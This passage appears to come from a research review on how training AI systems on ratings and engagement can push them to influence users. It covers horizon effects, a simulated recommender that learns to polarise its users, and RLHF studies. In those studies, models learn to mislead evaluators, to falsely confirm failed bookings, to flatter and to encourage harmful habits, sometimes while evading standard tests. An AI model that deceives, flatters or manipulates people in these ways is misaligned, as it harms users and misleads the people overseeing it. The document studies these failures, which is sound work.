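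For the person with scores of 5, 0, 25 and 20, replanning makes matters worse. A system that always looks two steps ahead will influence them now and plan to stop at the next step, when inaction would score 25. But at that step it makes the same plan again, so it keeps influencing the person, scoring 20 each time, and never reaches the inaction that both selves would have preferred.

Changing a person's preferences can also be worthwhile only at intermediate horizons. In another example from Carroll and colleagues, doing nothing gives a reward of 1 at every step. Influencing the person gives a reward of -10 at each of the first two steps, and the change takes hold only after the second. From the third step on, continued influence gives 9, then 8, then 7, and the reward keeps falling by one until it becomes negative. A craze for a game might follow this pattern if it takes some persuasion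 to start and then slowly loses its appeal.

Influence is optimal only for horizons from 6 to 15. With a horizon of one, there is no meaningful change. After five steps, the running totals are 4 for influence and 5 for inaction. After six, they are 10 and 6, and influence stays ahead through the fifteenth step, when the totals are 19 and 15. At the sixteenth, it falls behind, 15 to 16, and never recovers. (These figures follow the paper's worked calculation. A summary table in the same appendix lists rewards one point lower, which would make influence optimal only from 7 to 12.) A designer who found that influence was optimal at a horizon of ten could remove the problem by shortening or lengthening the horizon enough, and one who started at three could create it by lengthening the horizon to eight.

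### Why researchers disagreed about horizons

Before the 2024 paper, researchers had drawn opposite conclusions about horizons. Krueger and colleagues, writing in 2020, and Carroll and colleagues, in the paper on manipulation, favoured keeping systems short-sighted so they would have no incentive to influence people. Everitt and colleagues, and later Farquhar and colleagues, gave examples where a single decision was enough to create such an incentive. Chen's work at YouTube suggested that a longer horizon could remove one. These positions are compatible because they concern influences whose losses and gains arrive at different times.

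| Kind of influence | Gain in reward | Cost in reward | Horizons at which it pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Converting Bob, under real-time reward | At later steps | At the first step | Long ones |
| Clickbait | Immediately | At later steps | Short ones |
| Flattery that the user never regrets | Immediately | None | All |
| The fading craze | At later steps, for a while | At the start, and again once the craze has faded | Intermediate ones |

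Keeping horizons short is sound advice against influence like Bob's conversion. But it doesn't prevent flattery that raises the rating of the answer containing it, and it can make clickbait worse. The paper on manipulation, which favors short horizons, suggests that one-step incentives may partly explain the spread of clickbait and angry posts on social media.

Carroll and colleagues describe a contrived case in which influencing people is optimal at every odd horizon and suboptimal at every even one. They expect real cases to be less erratic, but conclude that changing the horizon alone can't guarantee that every incentive to influence people is removed. A designer has to know which kinds of influence are likely in a given product and when each would affect the ratings.

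### A simulated recommender that polarises its users

The examples so far show what an optimal policy would do. Kasirzadeh and Evans tested whether a learning algorithm would find such a policy by trial and error. Their simulated recommender shows a user 30 political articles in a row, each from a left-wing, centrist or right-wing source, and receives 1 point per click. A discount factor of 0.999 makes the thirtieth click worth about 97% as much as the first, so planning ahead can increase the recommender's total reward.

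Each simulated user consists of three probabilities, one for clicking on an article from each source:

| User | Left-wing source | Centrist source | Right-wing source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong left | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Moderate left | 0.3 | 0.25 | 0.1 |
| Centrist | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| Moderate right | 0.1 | 0.25 | 0.3 |
| Strong right | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.4 |

The recommender doesn't have access to these probabilities, only to how many articles it has shown from each source and how many of them the user clicked. In the simulation, whenever a left-wing user receives a right-wing article, their probability of clicking on left-wing articles is multiplied by a random factor that averages more than one, and the same happens in reverse for right-wing users. This rule comes from research by Christopher Bail and colleagues, who found that seeing opposing views on social media can make people more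 polarised.

The recommender learned by Q-learning, an algorithm that estimates the total future reward of each action in each situation and updates those estimates as rewards come in. Kasirzadeh and Evans chose the basic version over the neural-network version that industry prefers, because the basic version provably converges on the best policy. A neural network might have learned a harmless policy even where a manipulative one earned more. They trained the recommender on runs of 30 articles, drawing a user at random for each run, and then evaluated it over 10,000 runs per user.

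With the two left-wing users, the trained recommender went through three phases. It showed mainly centrist and left-wing articles for roughly the first quarter of the run, and the responses revealed what kind of user it had. In the second quarter it showed mostly right-wing articles, which these users rarely clicked on. In the second half it went back to left-wing articles, which they now clicked on more often. It did the same with right-wing users, with left and right swapped, and mostly showed the centrist user centrist articles. The same phases appeared with four users who were not in its training, including one with a probability of 0.5 for left-wing articles and 0.05 for the rest.

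The second phase makes sense only with a horizon longer than one. For the strong left user, a right-wing article gets 0.1 clicks on average and a left-wing article 0.4, so single-step training would never favour the right-wing article once the recommender had identified the user. The first phase also needs a longer horizon, but there is nothing wrong with using a few recommendations to find out what someone likes. This is one of the main benefits of planning ahead, and a designer who shortened the horizon to prevent the polarising would lose some of it.

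The gain from polarising the user depends on the size of the random factor, which the paper does not specify. Suppose it is always 1.1 and the recommender has already identified the user as the strong left one. Showing 30 left-wing articles would get 12 clicks on average. Showing seven right-wing articles first would raise the user's probability of clicking on left-wing ones from 0.4 to 0.75, the highest value the main text allows, and would get about 18 clicks over the whole run. (With the appendix's ceiling of 1.0, the best plan would get 21.) If the factor were only 1.02, even one right-wing article would lose more clicks than it gained over the rest of the run, so the best plan would be to leave the user's politics unchanged.

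Kasirzadeh and Evans also tried a cruder recommender, which chose sources at random for the first third of the run and then stuck to the one with the best record so far. It earned about as much reward as the trained recommender. They find this more concerning, because retraining repeatedly produced the manipulative policy even though another policy with similar rewards was available. But the cruder recommender also influences users. About a third of its random choices come from the opposing side, so it accidentally polarises left-wing and right-wing users and then gains reward from the polarisation. A better comparison would use a recommender trained on users whose preferences never change, which is also how the paper defines when a policy exploits its influence on users.

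The simulation shows that an ordinary algorithm, with no instruction to manipulate anyone and no explicit model of the user's opinions, can learn that changing the user increases its reward. It can't show that real users would change in this way, because the researchers built the effect in. They also assumed that centrists don't respond, which is why the centrist user was unaffected. In the simulation, the effect never wears off, and no user gets annoyed by a run of unwelcome articles and closes the app. If users did leave, the algorithm would lose far more reward in the second phase. Kasirzadeh and Evans call the setting highly abstracted and suggest adding more sources, longer runs and users whose views also shift for reasons unrelated to the recommender.

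## How single-step training can still change people over time

The simulated recommender of Kasirzadeh and Evans learned to polarise its users because its training added up thirty clicks. Chatbot training mostly scores one answer at a time, so an answer gets no credit for its effect on later ratings. Such training can still change lasting preferences. The score for an answer may depend on what the user does the following week. A company may also train several versions, each on single answers, and keep the one whose users come back most. Finally, an answer chosen to get a thumbs-up now may change the user as a by-product, and the changed user will then rate the answers that train the next version.

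### When the metric covers later behaviour

According to Carroll and colleagues, YouTube's recommender in 2016 chose videos one at a time, based on each video's predicted effect on the user's watch time for the whole session. Some people who build recommenders had told them that this practice, combined with regular retraining, leads to the same result as long-horizon reinforcement learning. They knew of no published version of this argument, so they wrote it down.

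The system has a predictor, Q̂(s, a), which estimates the long-term metric for a user in context *s* who receives recommendation *a*. The company then repeats three steps:

1. Deploy the policy that always picks the *a* with the highest Q̂(s, a).
2. Record how users respond, including the long-term metric.
3. Train the predictor further on these records, and go back to the first step.

The predictor's estimate covers both the video and everything that follows it under the current recommender, so step 3 is what reinforcement learning textbooks call policy evaluation. Switching to the option with the highest estimate is policy improvement. Alternating the two leads to the best policy for the full metric if the estimates are accurate enough.

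A session of two videos shows how a plan can emerge from single choices. Suppose that an episode of a certain serial leaves the viewer hooked, and that people watch for the following number of minutes:

| Viewer | Documentary | Serial |
|---|---|---|
| Fresh | 10 | 6 |
| Hooked | 5 | 20 |

If the recommender maximised only the minutes spent on the next video, it would open with the documentary and hook nobody. Suppose instead that it maximises session watch time and starts out showing documentaries, except in rare random tests. In the first batch of data, sessions that open with a documentary last about 20 minutes and those that open with the serial about 11, because the recommender usually follows the serial with a documentary. The retrained recommender therefore still opens with the documentary. But hooked viewers preferred the serial in the tests, so it now shows it to them. In the next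 batch, sessions that open with the serial last about 26 minutes. After another retraining, the recommender opens with the serial and hooks everyone.

This works only if the recommender sometimes recommends the serial, can tell viewers who are hooked from those who aren't yet, and learns mainly from recent data, since older logs come from sessions under an older policy. Carroll and colleagues add that good estimates are hard to get, that users and content keep changing, and that platforms filter and reorder recommendations for variety. As of 2024, nobody had studied how much these factors weaken the effect.

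On this argument, the effective horizon of training is the longest period its metric covers. Session watch time can reward a change in the person that happens within an evening, and a thirty-day return rate can reward one that takes a month. If OpenAI turned its promised attention to long-term satisfaction into a score for each answer, the training would look single-step but have a long effective horizon.

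### Selection between systems that learn one step at a time

Even when each learner is trained only on its immediate reward, a procedure that chooses between learners may respond to more than that reward. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) studies this by distinguishing between what is rewarded and what a system learns. An incentive is revealed if the learner, given enough capacity and experience, would learn the rewarded behaviour more often than chance. Otherwise, it is hidden. Single-step training is supposed to hide the incentive to change users, and the paper examines what might reveal it while the reward stays the same.

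The main suspected cause was population-based training, in which many copies of a learner train side by side. After a set interval, an outer procedure replaces the worst 20% with copies of the best 20% and randomly adjusts settings such as the learning rate. By then, each learner's earlier actions have affected the conditions it faces.

They built two tiny problems, which they call unit tests, where a learner can give up some performance now to make its environment easier later. One is a prisoner's dilemma that an agent plays against its own previous move:

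| Previous move | Defect now | Cooperate now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected | −0.5 | −1 |
| Cooperated | 0.5 | 0 |

Defecting always earns half a point more immediately but lowers the next move's reward by a full point. A truly single-step learner should therefore defect, and doing so passes the test, even though permanent cooperation would average 0 and permanent defection −0.5. Cooperating is like what Russell's recommender does when it gives up clicks today to make the user more predictable.

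The other problem involves prediction. A learner guesses two random numbers that both average zero, so its best guess is zero for each. But guessing above 0.5 for one makes the other perfectly predictable at the next step. Such a guess adds at least 0.25 to the expected squared error now, and it is worth making in the long run if the other number's variance is larger than the increase.

Ordinary learners almost never failed either test. Learners in population-based training often did, especially in large populations (the researchers tried 10, 100 and 1,000 learners in the dilemma) and with short intervals between rounds of selection.

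Some agents failed even when selection was based on a single step's reward. Krueger and colleagues explain this with an example of five agents that all cooperate and earn 0. One switches to defecting and earns 0.5, so selection copies it over a cooperator. On the next move, the copy also earns 0.5, but the original earns −0.5 because of its own earlier defection. One move later, both defectors earn −0.5, less than the remaining cooperators, and selection begins to overwrite them.

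An outer loop isn't strictly necessary. Q-learning, set to ignore all future reward, settled on cooperation in 10 of 30 runs. An agent that rarely changes its move mostly sees cooperation following cooperation, which earns 0, and defection following defection, which earns −0.5, so its averages can make cooperation look as good as defection. To get this result, the researchers had to plant one memory of a bad defection and set the previous move to "cooperate" at the start. Without that setup, every agent learned to defect. The failures persisted when the researchers extended the runs from 3,000 steps to 50,000.

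Another experiment used a toy news recommender with ten types of user and ten types of article. Seeing an article on a topic always increases a user type's interest in that topic, and types that like what they see visit more often. With selection among 20 recommenders, accuracy rose faster, and users' interests shifted faster and further. The audience also changed faster, typically ending up as a single type of user. Among recommenders with the same accuracy, selection produced larger shifts than ordinary training when accuracy was above 60%, and smaller shifts when it was below.

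Only the shift in interests resembles a lasting preference change. A recommender that drives away hard-to-predict users ends up with a more predictable audience without changing anyone's tastes. The simulation has both effects built in, so it can show that selection amplifies them but not how strong they are in real audiences.

The proposed remedy, context swapping, rotates the learners through parallel copies of the environment, so if a learner makes its environment easier, the rival that arrives next gets the benefit. This reduced failures on both unit tests to nearly the ordinary level, although with ten learners and selection after every step, agents still cooperated up to 20% of the time. Swapping didn't work in the news recommender. The copies diverged, so a recommendation that suited one audience no longer suited another, and swapping had no clear effect on the shift in users when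 combined with selection.

### Lasting change as a by-product

Single-step training can change people even without a long-term metric or selection, if the answers that earn the best rating today also happen to have that effect. Suppose a flattering answer to the novelist earns an 8 and an honest one earns a 7, and each flattering answer also makes the novelist slightly fonder of admiration. Single-step training favors flattery because it earns the higher rating, and the novelist's taste for admiration grows as a side effect.

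Whether training gives an "incentive" to change a person's later taste depends on the definition. Under the narrow definition, called an instrumental control incentive, it doesn't, because today's rating can't depend on the person's taste next month.

The broad definition of Carroll and colleagues, which uses the inaction baseline, applies to the whole course of a person's cognitive states. It requires that, for every optimal policy π*,

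P(θ₀, θ₁, θ₂, … | π*) ≠ P(θ₀, θ₁, θ₂, … | inaction)

Flattery is the only optimal policy here and it changes the writer, so there is an incentive under the broad definition, which requires every optimal policy to change the writer. If honesty also earned 8 and left the writer's tastes as they would have been anyway, there would be no such incentive, even though training might still produce flattery.

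There is a good argument for the narrow definition. Lasting changes in people are a by-product of single-step training, which doesn't optimise for them, whereas training on next month's visits would favour the more habit-forming of two equally rated answers. Carroll and colleagues note that earlier work therefore tended to assume that accidental effects are less harmful than effects that increase the system's reward. They doubt that this holds in general, partly because Farquhar and colleagues, who gave the assumption a precise form, found that their own simulated recommender violated it. By-products also needn't be small or random, since a thousand flattering answers all push the novelist the same way.

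Krueger and colleagues distinguish removing a system's incentive to change people's preferences from giving it an incentive to preserve them. They often prefer the first approach, because good arguments and evidence ought to be able to change people's minds.

### When the changed person rates the next version

A by-product starts to affect training once the company collects new ratings. Suppose the company decides to subtract two points from flattering answers. Under the novelist's original ratings, this would be enough, because flattery would fall to 6 and honesty would stay at 7. But if months of praise have already lowered the novelist's rating of honest answers to 5, flattery still scores one point higher. The first round of training has made the second harder to correct, even though each round used only its own ratings.

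This kind of retraining differs from maximising a long-term metric because it never rewards the earlier flattery for its effect on later ratings, so it has no built-in tendency to make people easier to please. If the novelist gets sick of compliments and rates them lower, the next version will flatter less. Whether repeated retraining amplifies a change or corrects it depends on how people respond to earlier outputs.

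Carroll and colleagues warn that using fresh ratings to keep a system in line with what people currently want may only confirm an earlier influence on them. Bob, once converted, will tell the people who retrain the system that he wants conspiracy theories. In another example, Charlie endorses unhealthy patterns of thought when a therapy chatbot first learns his preferences. The chatbot then encourages those patterns, which Charlie might otherwise have come to question. He could therefore still endorse them when asked again later.

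A chatbot's style can also drift between versions when nobody's preferences have changed. Nie, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *CharacterFlywheel*, describe how Meta repeatedly retrained a social chatbot on its latest conversations. In one experiment, they removed all emojis from the answers before scoring them, so emojis could not affect the score. The average number of emojis per answer still rose from 0.2 to 0.48 over 120 training steps. They explain that the model imitates the style of earlier turns in the conversation. A habit can therefore pass from one version to the next through the text alone.

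Their reward models also went out of date. One trained on data up to September 2024 matched annotators' choices on 72.5% of comparisons in the September batch but only 57.5% in December's. The drop probably reflects changes in the product that the conversations came from rather than changing taste, since the raters were trained annotators working to nearly constant guidelines.

### What companies optimise, and what memory adds

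Meta's chatbot, which plays characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger, is an unusually well-documented case of single-step training inside a longer loop. Nie and colleagues hold the conversation so far fixed and optimise only the next answer, mainly against a model of annotators' choices. They then give the new version to randomly chosen users for a week and compare them with users of the old version on how often and how much they chat. Of the eight versions released between the public launch in July 2024 and April 2025, seven increased engagement. The largest gains were 8.8% in breadth (roughly, how regularly people used the chatbot) and 19.4% in depth (how much its users chatted with it).

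This is a far weaker selection procedure than a population of 1,000 learners. But users stay with one version all week, so that version benefits from whatever it has done to them, which is what context swapping was meant to prevent. The nearest equivalent of swapping would be to move users between versions every day. Still, the gains may come from better conversation rather than a new craving for it, and a week of chat counts isn't enough to tell which.

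Meta also trained models to predict whether a user would give a thumbs-up or continue the conversation within ten minutes. Nie and colleagues used these predictions to help choose fine-tuning examples, but not in reinforcement learning. Users often press thumbs-up at the end of a conversation, when they are saying thank you or goodnight, so a model trained to predict thumbs-ups learns to favour flattery.

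At OpenAI, too, behaviour over several days has influenced which version users get. The company describes its reinforcement learning as rating the responses a model writes to a prompt. But *What OpenAI Did When ChatGPT Users Lost Touch With Reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025) reports that the flattering GPT-4o update of April 2025 was one of many candidates, and that users in trials preferred its answers and were more likely to return daily. The team responsible for ChatGPT's tone said that it felt off, but the company released it anyway. The return rate thus helped get a flattering model chosen, though users may have come back because they enjoyed flattery from the first day.

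OpenAI's *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025) says the company pays attention to whether people return daily, weekly or monthly, and is improving how it measures long-term usefulness. It presents these as measures of success, not as a reward used in training. Meta had not moved to optimising over whole conversations either. Nie and colleagues list better methods for optimising over many turns among the unsolved problems.

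There are also signs of the retraining loop. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that when OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with the less validating GPT-5, some users complained that the new model was colder and that they had lost a friend. By October 2025 the head of ChatGPT had told staff that the safer version wasn't connecting with users, and a memo set a goal of 5% more daily users by the end of the year. The company also let customers choose a friendlier personality. Perhaps GPT-4o had led these users to want warmth and they judged GPT-5 by that standard, or perhaps they had wanted warmth all along.

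The parts of each mechanism therefore exist in real products, but the step in which a changed preference feeds back into training has been demonstrated only in models.

| Source of the change | Seen in deployed systems | Shown only in theory or simulation |
|---|---|---|
| Long-term metric | Choosing videos by session watch time | Retraining that arrives at a plan to change users |
| Selection between versions | Choosing chatbots by engagement or return rates | Selection that favours a system because it changed its users |
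| By-product | Reports of users affected for weeks or months, without a comparison group | Lasting preference change caused by answers chosen only for their immediate rating |
| Changed raters | Retraining on recent conversations and feedback | Ratings from people whom the previous version had changed |

Memory across sessions makes several of these mechanisms easier. The recommender in the two-video example could exploit hooked viewers only because it could recognise them, and an assistant that remembers last month's conversations can likewise identify users who have come to expect praise. Memory gives a single-step policy more information for tailoring an answer to one person, though it doesn't by itself lengthen the training horizon. After the GPT-4o episode, OpenAI said that memory had made sycophancy worse in some cases, but that it had no evidence that memory increased sycophancy broadly.

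There is little data on how chatbot memory affects users over months. *MemUse* (2026) describes a four-month trial of a chatbot that rotated users through different kinds of memory. Sessions fell from 13.4 to 10.3 per user per month, while the words in each session rose from 152 to 245, which the paper interprets as deepening engagement. But the trial had a target of 2,000 words a month, and people who logged in less often while still trying to meet it would have produced similar figures.

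## Language models trained on ratings that can be influenced

Researchers can test for momentary influence by training a language model on ratings and checking whether the ratings rise by more than the answers improve. This doesn't require following users for months, which is one reason the evidence on momentary influence is much better than the evidence on lasting changes in preference. The best-known experiments date from 2023 and 2024 and used models that are now old and mostly small. Later work has complicated the interpretation of their results, partly by showing that a model can flatter people before it is trained on any ratings.

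### What raters rewarded

To test whether raters reward flattery, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, examined 15,000 pairs of answers from a public Anthropic dataset in which crowdworkers had picked the more helpful answer. GPT-4 compared the answers in each pair on 23 features, such as truthfulness, assertiveness and agreement with the user's views. A statistical model then estimated how much each feature affected the choice. No single feature changed an answer's chance of being chosen by more than about six percentage points, but matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the most influential features. Truthfulness also made an answer more likely to be chosen.

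In a second experiment, a user stated one of 266 misconceptions and asked for a comment. The researchers scored replies with the preference model (another name for a reward model) that Anthropic had used to train its assistant Claude 2. A persuasive reply that agreed with the user scored higher than a correction with no explanation for 95% of the misconceptions. Corrections that explained the mistake did much better, though on the hardest misconceptions the agreeing reply still scored higher 45% of the time. Crowdworkers also tended to prefer the explained correction, but like the model, they became less reliable as the misconceptions got harder.

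These crowdworkers did not hold the misconceptions, so replies that agreed with the misconceptions could not flatter them. They also had no internet access, so a false reply could persuade them by sounding right. The test was demanding because each agreeing reply was the best of 4,096 attempts and probably more persuasive than anything an ordinary assistant of 2023 would have written.

Optimising against the preference model had mixed effects on sycophancy. During reinforcement learning, Claude 2 increasingly praised texts that users liked and repeated users' mistakes. But when the researchers used the preference model to pick the best of several answers from another model, the chosen answers repeated fewer mistakes than average. Claude 2 was also sycophantic before reinforcement learning began. The study therefore showed that raters sometimes reward agreement, but not how much of an assistant's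 sycophancy comes from their ratings.

### Training that made wrong answers more convincing

A year later, *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) measured how such training affects evaluators' judgement, using two tasks with known answers. In one, a model answered a question about a long passage and argued for its answer, and evaluators had three minutes to decide whether it was right. In the other, a model wrote a program, and evaluators with Python experience had ten minutes to test it.

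For the questions, the researchers trained a model with seven billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a neural network) using two reward models. One was trained on general chatbot comparisons and the other on people's judgments on this kind of question. Approval rose in every case, while correctness barely changed.

| Task and reward | Rise in approval | Evaluators' error rate, before and after | Wrong outputs that evaluators accepted, before and after |
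|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, general reward model | 9.4 points | 40.8%, 48.2% | 46.7%, 70.2% |
| Questions, specialised reward model | 6.0 points | 42.9%, 58.5% | 41.0%, 65.1% |
| Programming | 14.3 points | 31.3%, 45.7% | 29.6%, 47.9% |

The last column covers only problems that the model got wrong both before and after training, so harder problems can't explain the rise. Laziness can't explain it either, because evaluators used their full three minutes on the questions in both conditions and spent slightly longer on the programs from the trained model. When the researchers trained models on the correct answers instead, correctness improved and the remaining errors misled people far less often.

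The trained model was better than the earlier model at arguing for wrong answers. It made up statistics that evaluators found authoritative, and it kept to one line of argument where the earlier model had sometimes contradicted itself. Its programs became harder to read, so evaluators relied on a few simple tests, which the programs passed. In one case, the evaluator accepted its program, which passed only 26.8% of the full set of tests, and rejected the earlier model's program, which passed 58.3%.

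No person rated the programs during training. Programs earned reward by passing the two simplest tests available, a rule the researchers chose because it resembled how people checked code. Training on this rule still produced programs that fooled people who checked them with their own tests. This supports the earlier argument that a reward model can pass on an incentive to influence raters even when no rater is present.

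Wen and colleagues paid evaluators more for correct verdicts, so the evaluators presumably wanted to get the verdict right both before and after the model was trained. Training the model changed what they believed about an answer, which makes this a clear case of momentary influence without any change in preference. The study did not test how large the effect would be with more time, better tools or more expert evaluators.

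### Simulated users who press thumbs-up

The evaluators in that study were strangers to the model. Williams and colleagues gave the model more to work with by training it on feedback from the simulated users it was talking to. They began with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small Meta model that had already gone through safety training, and repeated the same cycle until the ratings stopped rising:

1. The current model talks to a new batch of simulated users.
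2. A second language model, told to take the user's perspective, rates each answer from 1 to 10.
3. The top sixteenth of conversations count as thumbs-up and the bottom sixteenth as thumbs-down.
4. Training makes answers like those in the first group more likely and answers like those in the second group less likely.

The simulated conversations covered four tasks and 28 topics, with about 128,000 starting prompts.

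| Task | Topics | Starting prompts | Turns | What the model learned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Therapy | 12, such as gambling, smoking and violence | 76,800 | 1 | To encourage the harmful habit |
| Political questions | 4 political outlooks | 12,800 | 1 | To agree strongly, even with extreme views |
| Booking | 4, such as flights and restaurants | 12,800 | 2 | To hide that the booking had failed |
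| Advice on a risky action | 8, such as drinking and skipping medication | 25,600 | 2 | To nudge the user into doing it |

Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds, although the original model rarely showed it outside the advice task. In one therapy conversation, a pharmacist with a gambling habit was thinking of taking medicine from work and selling it to buy lottery tickets. The trained model called the plan clever, described the theft as borrowing, and explained how to keep it from showing in the stock records. The same pattern appeared in Google's Gemma-2 models, with up to 27 billion parameters.

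The therapy and political conversations ended after one answer, so the model learned to encourage addicts and flatter extremists from the rating of that answer alone. This is the single-step case of the flattered novelist, produced by an actual training run.

The booking task is a clearer case of influence than the political questions. The user couldn't see that the booking tool had returned an error, and tended to give a low rating when told about it. The model learned to claim that the booking had gone through, to carry on as if nothing had happened, or to cast doubt on the trip itself. A user who believed the false confirmation rated the answer highly because of that belief. One could object that users who had asked for permission or agreement were not influenced and simply got what they liked, and this objection has some force for the political questions.

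The advice task differs because the model could raise the second rating by changing what happened after its first answer. A user might ask whether online bingo is a safe way to relax. After the model replied, another language model estimated the probability that the user would try it, and the program used that probability to decide at random whether they did. Users who took the risky action had a good experience and tended to rate the rest of the conversation more highly. Training scored each conversation by its average rating, so a first answer that got the user to act also received credit for the second rating, and the model learned to leave out the risks.

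With a horizon of two, a model can learn to steer someone now for the sake of a rating later. But it changed only the user's action and the experience that followed, and the researchers had written the reward for this into the simulation. They concede that it is unrealistic for harmful choices to turn out so well.

The simulation couldn't capture lasting changes in preference. Each starting prompt introduced a new character who existed only for that conversation, so no user came back with a taste for encouragement that an earlier version of the model had created. The experiment therefore can't show whether training would change people's lasting preferences.

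Williams and colleagues also tried horizons of up to ten conversational turns and found no significant increase in harmful behaviour over one or two. They attribute this to unstable training and expect better methods to make long-horizon influence more effective.

### Two users in a hundred

Because most people would not approve of a therapist recommending drugs, Williams and colleagues repeated the therapy experiment with a mixed population, in which only some users rewarded harmful encouragement. They gave the model notes about each user, written as if from earlier conversations. The notes described susceptible users as gullible or overdependent on the chatbot, and the others as independent.

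Even when only 2% of users were susceptible, the model learned to encourage harmful behaviour in those users and give everyone else appropriate advice. As with the 30 susceptible writers in 100, the model got the highest ratings by treating susceptible people differently from the rest. This holds for any share of susceptible users, as long as training includes enough of them for the model to learn to tell them apart.

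The model could also identify susceptible users from a clue that didn't mention gullibility. In one variation, half the users were susceptible and liked red, while the other half liked blue, and the model learned to use the colour even faster. In another, both kinds of user began with identical messages, so the model had to tell them apart during the conversation. It behaved harmfully in 75% of conversations with susceptible users and 20% of those with the others.

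Standard tests mostly failed to detect this. Scores on the sycophancy tests of Sharma and colleagues, and on a test for toxic language, often stayed the same after training. When 2% of users were susceptible, the scores were no different from the original model's. A test is unlikely to provoke the behaviour if it never presents the relevant kind of user.

The researchers also had limited success preventing it. Mixing in ordinary safety examples barely reduced the harm in therapy conversations, even when they made up as much as 75% of the training data. The examples did improve the model's scores on the public tests, which could make a harmful model look safe.

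Having another language model remove harmful conversations before training worked better, but not reliably. In the therapy and political tasks, the filter caught most blatant cases, but the model still learned harmful behaviour from borderline ones that got through. In the booking task, the filter had access to the error message and instructions that hiding it counted as deception. The trained model stopped falsely claiming that bookings had succeeded and instead talked users out of booking, which is harder to spot.

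Each of the therapy model's training conversations ended after one answer, so no answer was ever rewarded for bringing a user back. Yet when the researchers asked a trained model to write out its reasoning, one result looked like long-term planning. The user was three days clean of methamphetamine and, according to the notes, depended heavily on the chatbot. The model wrote that it should validate his beliefs "to keep him coming back to therapy", then advised him to take a small hit. The researchers had pressed the model to explain its motives, and they warn that written reasoning may not reflect how a model reaches its answer. They found that the model's reasoning usually justified whatever the ratings had rewarded, most often by appealing to the user's own good.

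### Reactions from real users

Williams and colleagues judged an experiment with real users to be too costly and, for these subjects, possibly unethical. Meta ran a milder one on its Meta AI chatbot. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a model for the chatbot partly on heart reactions, which users leave on about one message in a thousand. They used a million examples to build a reward model that predicts whether an answer will get a heart, and combined it with separate reward models for helpfulness and safety.

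In a live randomised test, users gave 9.7% more heart reactions to a model trained with a small weight on predicted hearts than to one trained with no weight, and 28% more to one trained with a larger weight. The most visible change was a more positive, bubbly tone. Helpfulness and safety scores fell, and helpfulness fell more at the larger weight. When the researchers pushed the optimisation too far, the model kept adding sign-offs such as "Bye! Sending Love!", probably because people often leave a heart as they end a chat.

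Meta assigned users at random, so the new model caused the increase in hearts. It is harder to tell whether the model swayed people's judgement or gave them more of what they already liked, since a warm answer can do both. The sign-offs are less ambiguous because they attract hearts without making the answer more useful.

Meta had chosen hearts partly because they correlate with continued use. A ten-point increase in the share of hearts on a user's first day was associated with 8% higher odds that the user was still active in the second week. This correlation among users doesn't show that a model which gets more hearts will keep more people. Meta still trained each answer only on its own predicted heart.

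The same kind of signal went wrong in ChatGPT with the flattering GPT-4o update of April 2025. According to OpenAI, the update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to several others, including signals for correctness and safety. It also included changes to memory and fresher data, and each change had looked beneficial on its own. OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes weakened the main signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check, and that user feedback probably amplified the shift because it can favour agreeable answers.

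The checks before release failed for a related reason. Automated tests of the model's behaviour looked good, but none of the tests required for release measured sycophancy. The company let a favourable user trial outweigh its testers' doubts, and it judges such trials partly by users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

User ratings therefore helped both to train the model and to decide whether the training had worked. If users give flattery a thumbs-up, more flattery will count as an improvement in a trial scored by thumbs-ups. A few months earlier, Wen and colleagues had similarly warned that the human developers who check a model's answers can also be misled.

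Two days after the release, OpenAI could see a problem. It changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the flattery, then restored the previous version. It has since promised to test for sycophancy as part of its release process and to let behaviour problems block a launch. OpenAI's account includes no comparison with the same update without the thumbs signal, so we have only the company's estimate of how much the ratings contributed.

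More recent data from Anthropic suggest that the problem isn't limited to GPT-4o. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, looked for conversations with Claude that risked distorting a user's view of reality, value judgements or actions. Severe cases were rare, and even the most common kind occurred in fewer than one conversation in a thousand. But among conversations that users had rated, those with a moderate or severe risk received a thumbs-up more often than the baseline. A preference model trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers also sometimes scored the riskier reply higher.

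Some users sent personal messages that Claude had written for them and later regretted it, saying things like "it wasn't me". A thumbs-up given when the draft appeared could not have reflected that regret. However, the researchers observed people who chose how to use the assistant, and those who want it to make their decisions may simply rate more generously. The researchers acknowledge that the ratings could reflect a genuine wish to defer.

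### How much of the flattery comes from ratings

By 2026, researchers had begun to question the common assumption that human ratings are the main cause of sycophancy. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) points out that earlier work often left it unclear whether the learned reward, the optimisation algorithm or both caused an increase in sycophancy.

One difficulty is that agreement is often correct. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, re-examined three sets of human comparisons, including the Anthropic dataset from the 2023 study, and recorded whether the user's claim deserved agreement. For each set, they took the share of comparisons in which people preferred the more agreeable answer and subtracted the share in which people preferred the less agreeable one. The difference was 10.6 percentage points in Anthropic's data and 8.6 in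 Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare answers to their own prompts. It was only 1.5 in Community Alignment, which collected choices from annotators in five countries. The preference for agreement was often strongest where the user was right.

But when users made mistaken claims about morality or their dealings with other people, the difference was 23.4 points in Chatbot Arena and −2.3 in Community Alignment. This is consistent with people being more easily swayed by answers to their own questions than by answers in an annotation task. However, the two projects also differed in their prompts, instructions and participants, so the comparison can't establish that this is the cause.

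Companies also use language models as judges, and these can reward flattery even when no susceptible person is involved. Bhattacharjee and colleagues trained a small Llama model using judges whose instructions emphasised values such as empathy and supportiveness. It agreed inappropriately 2.95 percentage points more often than models trained with the same values played down. The researchers deliberately chose values likely to have this effect; among randomly chosen values, some increased inappropriate agreement and others reduced it.

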